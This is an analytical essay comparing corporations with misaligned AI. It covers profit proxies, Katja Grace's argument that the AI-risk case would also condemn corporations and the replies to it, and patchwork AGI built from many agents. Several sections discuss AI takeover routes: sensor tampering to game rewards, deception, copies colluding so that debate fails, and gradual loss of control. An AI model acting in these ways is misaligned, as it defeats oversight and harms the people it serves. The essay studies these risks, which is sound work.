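The harm done by the change is harder to measure. A Facebook spokesman replied that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Guess and colleagues described an experiment in which Facebook removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions became no less polarised. But the experiment couldn't test the effect that the Polish party described, because publishers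 and parties write for everybody, and removing reshares from a few feeds gives them no reason to become more civil.

### Do firms maximise profit?

Lent's version of the comparison, and to some extent O'Reilly's, assumes that companies maximise profit. Stross agrees with Cory Doctorow that the legal duty to do so, which many people believe exists, is a "lie", and they are mostly right.

The case usually cited is *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said that he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The court declared that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But it let Ford build his large new factory, because the judges didn't consider themselves business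 experts.

American courts still defer to directors in this way. Under the business judgement rule, a court won't overturn a decision they made in good faith, with proper information and no conflict of interest. Directors who want to raise wages can argue that this will reduce staff turnover, and the court won't check their calculations. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court noted that modern corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

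The duty is stricter in some situations. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, directors who sell control of a company for cash must seek the best price. In 2010 a Delaware court also struck down a scheme by Craigslist's controlling owners to protect its community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder, because they had openly admitted that they weren't trying to increase the company's value. Britain's Companies Act of 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while having regard to employees, suppliers, the community and the environment. None of these rules requires directors to maximise profit, though directors who openly reject profit are taking a risk in Delaware.

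Share ownership and pay probably matter more than the law does. Shareholders can replace the board, and a company whose shares are cheap may attract a buyer who replaces everyone. Without that pressure, managers tend to pursue their own interests. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) treats this as a problem between a principal, who owns the business, and an agent, who runs it and wants other things. Stock options are one solution because they bring managers' interests closer to those of shareholders. O'Reilly complains that this takes managers further from everyone else, an example of how aligning a system with one group of people can make it more dangerous to another.

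Real companies do not always maximize their own value. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan studied American companies after state laws had made hostile takeovers harder. Managers raised wages, closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and profitability fell. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and more than three quarters said they would give up some economic value to make reported earnings look smoother. Doing so games a proxy for a proxy, since earnings stand in for the company's value, which itself stands in for whatever good the company does.

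Companies also miss out on profit without meaning to. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food and drugstore chains charge nearly the same prices in rich and poor areas, even though customers in some places care much more about price than in others. They estimated that the typical chain loses $16 million of profit a year as a result.

Competition removes companies that keep losing money, but it doesn't make the survivors perfect at maximizing profit. Most large companies seem to lean heavily towards profit, and more so when their executives own shares. That is enough to explain the harm done by tobacco companies and Facebook, but the paperclip story requires a machine that misses no opportunity, however small. Because companies pursue profit imperfectly, a bad target can do less damage, which matters for the researcher Katja Grace's argument that the usual case for AI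 risk would count against corporations as well.

### People who refuse

Defenders of companies can reply that staff sometimes refuse orders or leak documents, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no staff who could do either. The cases of DeNoble, Wigand, Haugen and Facebook's data scientists all support this objection.

Employees' objections are a limited check on a company's conduct. The company can dismiss people who object, or they leave in disgust, and the staff who remain mind less. Dividing up work can also hide its purpose. A chemist can adjust a filter, and a lawyer can approve a research grant, without either deciding to deceive anyone.

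A rough calculation shows how weak this safeguard can be. If 100 people in an industry know a damaging secret, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is less than 1 per cent. The tobacco companies kept most of their internal research private for about forty years, until many of their documents came out in the 1990s. For 100 people to have an even chance of keeping a secret that long, each could have only about a 1 in 5,800 chance of revealing it in any year. These people didn't decide independently, though, and many had contracts and salaries to protect. The danger of smoking was also public knowledge by 1964, so the companies were mainly hiding what they themselves knew.

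The chance that employees will refuse an order is a weak safeguard but still worth having, and companies could lose it by replacing employees with AI. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* imagines companies with robot workers, automated management and automated investors. If the workers were copies of one AI model, they would probably all refuse an order or all obey it, so if one obeyed, there might be nobody left to object. Researchers have only begun to test how teams of AI systems behave in such situations.

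### Why single out firms?

Governments and religions also outlive their members, collect money and resist reform. Some critics therefore suspect that people who call only corporations misaligned AIs are using AI terms to attack capitalism. One reader of Alexander's essay wrote that the idea seemed insightful until he thought about it for a few minutes and saw how much motivated reasoning it takes to single out corporations.

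The critics are right that organizations can pursue bad proxies without a profit motive. Bevan and Hood described in 2006 how some English hospitals, given a target of treating emergency patients within four hours, left patients waiting in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they came through the door. The consequences were far worse in China during the Great Leap Forward, when local officials exaggerated harvests to satisfy their superiors. The state took its share of the grain based on the exaggerated figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

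Companies still deserve particular attention because profit is a single number that managers can calculate every quarter. Churches and parliaments have no comparable score, and a clear score makes it easier to optimise hard for the wrong thing. But this is true of any organisation with a strict numerical target, so it supports a claim about targets rather than capitalism. The claim also has to allow for the good that profit-seeking does, which few people would expect of a paperclip maximiser. Wei quotes a writer who thinks that profit-maximising companies have, broadly speaking, added a lot of value to the world, but that corporate profit-seeking also does harm in many important cases.

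Another complaint is that the label draws attention away from AI risk. Millions of people already campaign about corporate power, and far fewer work on the risks of advanced AI. Even if the comparison is accurate, it may do harm if it persuades some of those working on AI risk to campaign about corporate power instead.

O'Reilly would reply that the two problems can't be separated, because AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that build and own them. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, quotes a later essay in which Chiang imagines an AI that obeys perfectly and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. Chiang thinks such software could easily do as much harm as the consulting firm McKinsey has, by helping companies make people's lives worse. This is a good argument for working on both problems, but it doesn't show that a company's aims are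 the main danger, because an AI that ignored its instructions could do harm even if a charity owned it.

### Contracts as a model for alignment

Lawyers and economists have long tried to make agents do what other people want, and some of what they learned may apply to AI. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare an AI's reward function with an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, because nobody can foresee them all, writing them down costs money, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter most. Reward functions leave gaps for much the same reasons.

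Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its designers never mentioned vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because law and custom fill in the gaps in the contract. The worker knows that the employer would be angry, that other people would think him careless, and that a court might read a duty of care into the contract.

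Economists also have advice for cases in which one can measure only part of a job. Suppose a warehouse earns £3 for each box it sends out, pays a packer £1 a box, and loses £10 whenever something breaks. The packer can rush 30 boxes an hour and break three, or pack 20 carefully and break none:

| | Packer's pay per hour | Warehouse's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing, at £1 a box | £30 | £30 |
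| Packing carefully, at £1 a box | £20 | £40 |
| Packing carefully, on a flat wage | £20 | £40 |

The packer will rush if he is paid £1 a box. A flat wage of £20 an hour removes his reason to rush, and the warehouse makes £10 more. Holmström and Milgrom worked out the general theory in 1991. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on the parts that can be measured. By the same reasoning, Facebook might have done better if its formula had given comments less than 30 times the weight of likes.

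The advice works for the packer because he has other reasons to do the job. On a flat wage he could pack nothing, but he doesn't, perhaps because he takes some pride in his work or because his supervisor would notice. If a program learned everything it does from its reward, weakening the reward might only make it worse at the job. Large language models also learn a great deal about human customs from text, and a current model would probably guess that it should go around the vase. That solves part of the problem Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described, but a system can know a custom without following it, just as Facebook's managers knew what their researchers had told them but did not always act on it.

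Company law also suggests ways to oversee AI. Directors owe a duty of loyalty, a broad standard that courts apply after the fact, so nobody has to list every forbidden act in advance. O'Reilly proposes that governments register powerful AI models the way they register companies, and require regular disclosure and audits. But an auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank statements, and there is no equally reliable record of a model's goals.

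Of the ways we control firms, punishment transfers worst to AI. Contracts and company law work partly because people fear losing their money, reputation or freedom, and a program has none of these in the ordinary sense. Courts also assume that the parties and the judge are about equally clever. A judge can often see through a dishonest director's excuse because she can imagine making it herself, but she might not notice that a much more capable system had done anything wrong.

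## The objection that the case for AI risk would also condemn corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examined the usual argument that advanced AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of something about as bad and as permanent. She replaced "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument and found that it still seemed to work. Profit-seeking corporations have done a great deal of harm, but none has wiped out humanity or taken control of the world, so the argument is either wrong or leaves something out.

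### The argument with one word changed

| | About AI | About corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and training may produce them by accident | Corporations are probably goal-directed, because owners gain from a firm that pursues a goal |
| Bad goals | Their goals will probably be disastrous for people, because good goals are hard to find and hard to instil, while some terrible ones are useful at first | Nobody knows how to write human values into a charter, and maximising revenue works well for a while |
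| Power | Enough systems with bad goals could take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering resources | Large corporations can do things no individual can, and they gather money and influence |
| Conclusion | The future will probably be very bad | The future will probably be very bad |

By "superhuman" Grace means somewhat more capable than the most capable person, which large firms are at some tasks. The second premise is especially easy to apply to firms, because her example of an AI with a terrible goal that is useful at first is one that only wants to maximise a company's revenue. Some details, such as being made by machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

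Grace expects people to reply that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that people who make the case for AI risk should then include these points and show that AI is different.

Her method works best against arguments presented as certain, because a single counterexample refutes them. Each step in the case for AI risk is only meant to be probable, so small differences between AI and corporations can add up. Suppose each of the three premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true of AI, given the ones before it, and a 30 per cent chance of being true of corporations. The chance that all three are true is then 51 per cent for AI and less than 3 per cent for corporations. Several moderate differences between AI and corporations would therefore be enough to defend the argument, without a decisive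 one.

### How coherent a firm is

One reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals single-mindedly is that inconsistent preferences are costly. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a little to swap it for a pear, pay again to get an orange, accept a banana in exchange, and pay once more to get an apple, ending up with the fruit it started with after three payments. An agent that notices this has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and if it succeeds completely, it will act as if it were maximising a single score.

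Yudkowsky's Arbital essay on corporations says they don't meet the conditions for this kind of consistency. Their staff don't all work toward the same goals, and an executive may reject a profitable plan for fear of prison. This is true, but he adds that individual people don't meet the conditions either, and Grace doubts that AI systems will. For example, an agent could decide to like oranges and pears equally and still have circular preferences.

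Grace describes a range of systems, from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She thinks many useful AI systems could be much less extreme than that machine. An AI might make forecasts and strategic plans, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because nobody designed it to act that way. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways.

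A firm's incoherence distinguishes it from an ideal maximiser, but perhaps not from the AI that people will build. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, avoid this problem by defining a goal-directed system as one that fairly reliably brings about some result, however it works inside. They think easy goals, like driving a car across town, are fairly safe. But people will also want AI to do things humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease, which will require methods nobody has thought of. Many of those methods may involve gathering resources or deceiving people.

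This is a good reply to Grace's doubts about AI, but it doesn't distinguish AI from firms. Many firms reliably bring about difficult results, and the tobacco companies found new ways to deceive people while doing so. Under Jenner and Treutlein's definition, the first premise is true of large corporations, so the argument survives only if AI differs from them on at least one of the other two premises.

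### How bad a firm's goals are

A goal doesn't have to match human values perfectly to be safe. Suppose the value an AI assigns to each possible outcome is never more than ε (epsilon) away from the true value. Then the outcome it ranks highest is worse than the truly best one by at most 2ε, because it can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. Grace thinks AI may get this close. She points out that programs learned to generate realistic human faces without leaving out the nose, an omission that would make a face look badly wrong.

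Jenner and Treutlein worry about a different kind of error, in which the AI's values are right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, people might train an AI by rewarding it whenever their cameras and sensors show that all is well. This works until the AI can tamper with the sensors. A few such cases are enough to cause a disaster, because an AI that searches for the highest score will tend to find them.

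Profit can also fail in this way as a guide to the public interest. It is a fairly good guide when a company sells bread but a terrible one when it sells cigarettes, and the pursuit of profit led companies to sell cigarettes. If errors of this kind were enough to cause an existential catastrophe, we would expect corporations to have caused one already. Defenders of the argument can reply that profit never diverges far enough from the public interest, or that no firm has had enough power to pursue profit to the worst possible outcome.

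The first answer is partly right, because corporations, unlike a paperclip maximiser, have human members who need to stay alive. Yudkowsky notes that even tobacco companies consist of people who might object to becoming paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors trapping itself into pressing a button that would turn them into paperclips, but few corporations act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once.

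This is one of the clearest differences between firms and AI, and it limits how bad a firm's goals can be. It protects people best from harm that is sudden, obvious and shared by everyone. It protects them much less when they are outsiders or the harm is slow. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Grace compiled with Nathan Young in 2024, gives the example of leaded petrol. Companies ignored signs that it was dangerous, even though their executives and their executives' children breathed the same air as everyone else. By one estimate, Americans born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead.

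Grace also says that people with bad values usually behave tolerably because crime would leave them worse off. Firms do too, because they respond to fines and lawsuits, and so might AI systems that care only about the near future. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game, for example, has no reason to spend that time earning money for a better chess computer. Jenner and Treutlein reply that an AI with a goal for the next few years might still seize power if it were powerful enough to do so within a year.

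### Whether a firm could take over

Grace points out that taking over the world would require enormous resources, even though controlling it would make most goals easier to achieve. Controlling the universe might help her find good romance, for example, but it isn't a sensible first step. Similarly, an AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might persuade people to buy far too much without ever finding that killing them was its best strategy.

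A firm's decision not to seize power can therefore be better evidence of its chances of success than of its goals. Suppose a company worth £100 billion cares only about money. Seizing control of a country would make it worth £10 trillion, and a failed attempt would leave it worth nothing. If the chance of success is 0.1 per cent, an attempt is worth £10 billion on average, so the company stays within the law. If the chance rose above 1 per cent, an attempt would be worth more than the company is now, and the company could turn to conspiracy even though its goals had not changed.

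Jenner and Treutlein rely mainly on this difference in power. They argue that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each consists of relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and have trouble coordinating. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million employees, or about one in 4,000 people worldwide. But a corporation's small size protects humanity less than it seems to. A commenter under their response points out that the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers.

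Yudkowsky gives a longer list of advantages that a superintelligent AI could have over a corporation:

- **Speed.** Firms, courts and regulators all think at human speed, while an AI might act before any of them could react. If it thought a thousand times faster than people and was two months ahead of the next project, it would have about 167 years' worth of thinking time before the other caught up. Speed is a safe assumption for many kinds of thinking, but factories and medical trials wouldn't run a thousand times faster just because the AI did.
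- **Copying.** A firm grows by hiring people, who then have to explain things to one another in words. An AI could run more copies of itself, or perhaps become one larger mind with much faster internal communication. Copying is the least speculative item on the list, since people already copy programs.
- **Coordination.** Yudkowsky imagines copies that cooperate perfectly. Present AI agents often coordinate badly, and identical copies could still have conflicting goals. If each copy wanted money for itself, they would be rivals.
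- **Self-improvement.** An AI could redesign the basic methods it thinks with, whereas a firm can't redesign its employees' brains. Grace replies that the speed of this process matters, since technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries. The comparison with firms can't settle how fast an AI would improve.
- **Rivals.** A corporation has to deal with other corporations, governments, trading partners and the public. A far more capable AI might be able to ignore them all, for instance by inventing weapons that nobody could resist.

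The last of these advantages depends on the others. AI systems will also have rivals, including other AI systems, unless speed or self-improvement gives one of them a large lead. If several remain about equally strong, they may restrain one another as corporations do.

Yudkowsky points out that much of the pressure on corporations falls on their directors personally. If a company murdered a competitor's chief executive, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to shareholders. An AI that ran its own operations wouldn't have this conflict of interest.

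Firms have advantages over AI too, such as legal personality and paid lobbyists. Grace notes that AI systems may have no money or legal rights, and that people may distrust them. She also thinks human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, not from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, for example, needed about 100,000 people and several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. By this reasoning, a large corporation should be better placed to take over than a single AI slightly smarter than a person.

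The corporate comparison is a strong objection to the claim that slightly superhuman AI would be enough for a catastrophe. It is much weaker against a claim about millions of fast copies of an AI, which could have a large group's advantages without being a group of people. Jenner and Treutlein, who don't claim that slightly superhuman AI would be enough, argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, so it wouldn't help much if the first superhuman ones were harmless.

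### Gradual loss of control

Under their response, one commenter objected that the power needed for a takeover also keeps rising, because people will get better at controlling AI and may use some AI systems to watch others. He compared this with the history of weapons. Over the centuries, a single soldier has become far more dangerous to civilians but still can't take over a country without other soldiers' help, and coups often fail because the plotters can't trust each other. He concluded that the risk depends heavily on whether AI systems will collude, so making them more cooperative could raise or lower it.

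Someone replied to the commenter that AI systems might not need to revolt openly. They could obey the law and leave people owning everything on paper, while people found it harder and harder to get what they wanted. The commenter answered that people already live with large corporations and states that sometimes outwit them. He had bought a few bad products because of clever marketing, but he still thought he was much better off than someone in the Stone Age.

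This is a reasonable defence of corporations, but it may not apply to stronger optimisers. The other side suggested that as the pursuit of a proxy becomes more effective, its benefits might rise at first and then fall. A company that advertises slightly better than its rivals may help customers find what they need, but one that could persuade anyone of anything wouldn't need a useful product. On this view, the good that companies have done is evidence only about the stage where the benefits are still rising.

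### Governments as a better test

Corporations may be the wrong organisations to compare with the most powerful AI. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the largest risks should come from the most powerful systems. If people on a planet where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family asked us whether large organisations are dangerous, we would mislead them by describing Walmart and leaving out Nazi Germany.

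Governments have done far more harm than companies. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Many scholars think his figure is too high, but even a much lower one would far exceed the harm done by most companies. Governments have also built thousands of nuclear weapons and come close to using them by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

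Companies may have a better record partly because governments don't let them become powerful enough to do worse. No government would allow a company to keep its own nuclear arsenal. The East India Company, which had much more freedom, was collecting Bengal's taxes when a famine began there in 1769. It kept collecting them while at least a million people died, or ten million by some estimates. In the early nineteenth century its army was larger than Britain's.

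If we put "government" into Grace's argument, the conclusion is still false, because governments haven't destroyed humanity, but it is no longer absurd. Anyone who warned in 1900 that powerful organisations with bad goals might kill tens of millions of people would have been right. The comparison therefore supports a serious fear of powerful systems, though it doesn't show that they usually cause extinction.

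Rivals of equal strength can restrain each other, but their rivalry can also create new dangers. The Allies stopped Nazi Germany because together they were stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union also restrained each other, but their rivalry produced most of the world's nuclear weapons. Several equally powerful AI systems might prevent any one of them from taking over and still be very dangerous to people.

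No government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Dictators grow old, and they need soldiers and officials to obey them. The harm done by Stalin and Mao became less severe after they died. An AI wouldn't die of old age, and it might not need human soldiers, so some of the limits on bad governments may not apply to it.

### Do people already control superhuman things?

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has argued that we know of few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. Bowkis (2025) disagrees in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, arguing that people already control nation states, which have abilities that no individual has, and have mostly directed them to humanity's benefit.

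But Bowkis adds that people have kept dangerous states and companies under control only by getting a similarly powerful organisation to reward or punish them. States impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws against misinformation on social media. A private citizen acting alone can't restrain Facebook, but may persuade a government to do it. The East India Company's rule in India likewise ended when the British state took over its powers in 1858.

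States are also an imperfect counterexample to Hinton's claim. The people who control a state are mostly inside it, as voters, officials and soldiers, and it can't do anything without some of them. And a state isn't more intelligent than its members at everything. A president can usually understand a foreign ministry's plan, even if he couldn't have collected all the information behind it, so controlling a state is different from controlling an AI whose plans nobody can understand.

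Bowkis suggests using AI systems against one another, as people use states. In a method called debate, two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and only the winner gets a reward. If one lies, the other gains by exposing the lie. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend, and Bowkis concedes that human judges may not be able to follow a debate between very capable systems. Debate would also fail if the two systems could agree to share the reward.

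*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* raises the possibility that people might avoid being overpowered by AI the same way they avoid being overpowered by companies, by keeping track of which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for customers. In the comments, one reader said that some corporations obviously would be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. Another asked what keeping them in check involves and whether the same methods would work on AI.

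The first reader answered that many of the methods would still be available but might not work as well. Governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford teams of accountants to look for loopholes. A company with general AI could put far more intelligence into the search. The worry is plausible, though the tax office could use AI too. The result would depend partly on whether loopholes are easier to find or to close, and on which side had the better systems.

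### What survival so far can show

Britain has let anyone register a company for about 180 years, and no company has caused an existential catastrophe. This rules out some frightening estimates of the risk but not all of them:

| Risk of catastrophe per year | Chance of surviving 180 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 84% |
| none | 100% |

Someone who initially thought these three possibilities equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 8 per cent, the second 42 per cent and the third 50 per cent. The evidence counts heavily against a risk of 1 per cent a year, but only slightly against a risk of 0.1 per cent. If a risk of 0.1 per cent a year continued for another thousand years, the chance of a catastrophe would be 63 per cent.

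Survival is also unusual evidence because nobody would be around to observe human extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the conclusions we draw from survival. It matters less for smaller disasters and narrow escapes, which leave witnesses. If corporations often came close to destroying humanity, we would expect to know of many near misses. There are few if any involving corporations, and several involving governments with nuclear weapons.

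The historical record is fairly good evidence that companies like those of the past are not an existential risk on the scale that Grace's substituted argument predicts. It is much weaker evidence about more powerful companies, because the risk could rise sharply once an organisation becomes strong enough to ignore the rest of the world.

### What the comparison can prove

Yudkowsky thinks people often misuse the comparison with corporations. Calling corporations superintelligences and then expecting AI to behave like them is, in his view, an example of the noncentral fallacy, which treats an unusual member of a category as if it were typical. The argument can also become "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing whatever comparison suits it.

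He thinks that inferring superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations is a version of the "harmless supernova" fallacy. People have survived many hot things, but that doesn't mean they would survive an exploding star. Finally, he thinks it derails the discussion to say that corporations are the *real* danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

The last charge applies to Lent's essay, which treats AI mainly as a distraction from corporate power. None of the charges fits Grace very well. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She claims only that the standard argument doesn't explain why AI is worse than a corporation, not that AI is as safe as one. Yudkowsky's list of differences responds to her objection by trying to supply the explanation she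 asked for.

People who worry about AI also argue by comparison. One argument on the AI Impacts list is that humans came to dominate other species through better cognitive and coordination abilities, so AI with better abilities will come to dominate humans. Someone who relies on this argument can't reject the corporate comparison merely because corporations differ from AI. Chimpanzees and humans differ from AI too, and people at least made corporations, like AI, to serve them.

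### A narrower argument

Jenner and Treutlein say that most of the gaps Grace found disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. They are right, but the new version covers fewer systems. Under the original argument, goal-directed systems with bad goals will probably cause a catastrophe once they surpass individual people, and the new version adds the condition that they can also become more powerful than all the people and organisations that might stop them.

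The narrower argument depends heavily on its extra condition. AI can almost certainly be copied more easily than an employee, and it can very likely think faster. It is much less certain that its copies will cooperate well, or that one system will get far enough ahead to have no serious rivals. The argument needs separate evidence about these things, because the general claim that intelligent systems seek power doesn't provide it.

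Some defenders would say that Bostrom and Yudkowsky always had very fast and powerful systems in mind. If so, Grace's objection applies only to the short version of the argument, and not to the longer version about such systems. The distinction still matters in practice, because if the short version were right, the first AI slightly smarter than any person would already be an emergency. Under the longer version, people may have time to learn from weaker systems, provided they notice when those systems begin to gain the advantages that firms lack.

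The narrower argument could also apply to corporations one day. One defender of the case for AI risk accepted that if people could combine into superintelligent corporations, those corporations would need good values built into them too. Human employees can't combine in that way, but a company that replaced them with fast, cooperative copies of an AI might become superintelligent. It would also lose the staff who would object if pursuing its goals meant killing people.

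## Patchwork AGI: whether many AI agents together can count as one general intelligence

A firm gets most of its general ability from employees who already had it. Narrow AI programs have no general ability to contribute, so if a group of them could handle nearly everything a person can, that ability would have to come from how they worked together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear in this form, which they call "patchwork AGI". Most AI safety research assumes that one laboratory will build one powerful system and can test it before release. But a patchwork might arise unplanned as companies connect their agents to one another, with no obvious time to test it.

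### General ability from narrow parts

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a forerunner of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as people needed them. Drexler argued that such a system could do almost anything without having goals of its own.

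Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are less sure that the combined system would be so tame. They expect some collections of AI agents to become group agents in List and Pettit's sense, with aims of their own. Others would trade with one another, as people do in financial markets.

Their main example is a financial report that no single agent can produce:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
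2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The agents differ in their tools as much as in their intelligence. If Agent A had a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code, it might not need the other agents. Tomašev and colleagues also point to differences in scaffolding, the software around a model that guides it through a task. Scaffolding that makes an agent better at accountancy may make it worse at other things, so even copies of one model can become different specialists.

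The agents also need a common way to find and talk to one another. Connecting every pair of 1,000 agents separately would take 499,500 links, but with a shared standard each agent needs only one. Two such standards are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. A network could become general suddenly if somebody added a coordinator that was much better at assigning tasks to agents.

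Their economic argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks. A business that needs to sort invoices will choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and even if the best models become cheap, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. Demand would then produce many different specialised models, and software to send each task to the right one. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs", something like a mature economy, rather than a particular machine.

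### How to recognise one

A patchwork AGI, like an economy, may have no clear starting date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to meet some standard of general intelligence. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and look for clusters of agents that repeatedly work together and exchange a lot of information.

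The test depends mostly on its breadth requirement, because any two programs with different skills can do something together that neither can do alone, such as translating a poem and setting it to music. But passing the test doesn't show that the network is *one* intelligence. Human markets would pass easily, since nobody could make a laptop alone, yet a market has no goals and nobody can give it any.

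*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence is mostly a collection of narrow, brittle kinds of expertise, so an "archipelago" of specialised programs would be genuine general intelligence too. This may be a fair description of much human skill, but people can also work on problems that fit none of their specialities. A network with no good way to handle new kinds of problems would lack this part of human intelligence, even if it contained a thousand experts.

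As with platforms, whether a network of agents is a single general intelligence depends on whether someone, or some part of the network, can direct the other agents to a new task. An automated company could meet this condition, but agents with separate owners would usually form an economy instead.

### A firm with software or an AI with staff?

The first patchwork systems will probably include people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably "trivializes" the idea, since a group with enough people is already general. They would still call a mixed system a patchwork AGI, in "a weaker sense", if people do only narrow, specialised or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

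A company that manages blocks of flats could reach that point in stages. At first its managers might use agents to write letters and compare quotes. Later the agents might collect the rent, decide which boiler to repair first and send out the plumbers. The company would still be a firm with software, much like a ride-hailing company whose programs assign rides to drivers, because managers would decide what the software is for. If the agents then began to choose which buildings to sell and which city to enter next, and the directors signed whatever the agents put in front of them, it would be more accurate to call the company an artificial intelligence with staff.

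From outside, the company would look much the same, with the same plumbers turning up and the same directors listed in the company register. Even if the directors approved every proposal, they might still be in charge, because they might simply agree with good proposals. We would learn more from a refusal. If the agents then changed course, people would still be in control. But directors who no longer understood the business well enough to refuse anything would have only formal control.

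This gives a partial answer to the puzzle about the firm that replaces its employees one at a time. The important change comes when agents take over setting the goals and coordinating the work, which could happen while thousands of people still work there. It might also never happen, even if agents did all the other work.

But a crude program could meet the weaker sense by picking a goal from a list, following a fixed checklist and hiring an expert for every difficult step. It would set the objectives and coordinate the work, while the experts supplied nearly all the intelligence. A better definition would also require the agents to be able to do most cognitive tasks without the experts.

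### What happens when agents work in teams

The hypothesis can be true only if agents gain more from working together than they lose. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on the total number of steps. In some teams, the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. Other teams had a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined the two.

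| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

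Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to find out why the results differed so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes no time, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. Tomašev and colleagues chose a very similar example, so theirs comes from the one kind of task in this experiment that strongly favours teams.

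Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, though this threshold is only a rough guide. Teams with a coordinator did 19 per cent worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. On office tasks, some teams gained slightly although a single agent already did well.

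A simple model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, helps to explain why good agents may gain less from discussion. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 20 per cent chance of being talked into the right answer, and a right agent has a 10 per cent chance of being talked out of it. A group that starts with half its members right will have 55 per cent right after one round. But a group that starts at 80 per cent will fall to 76. Either way, if the discussion goes on, the share drifts towards two thirds:

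p* = a / (a + b)
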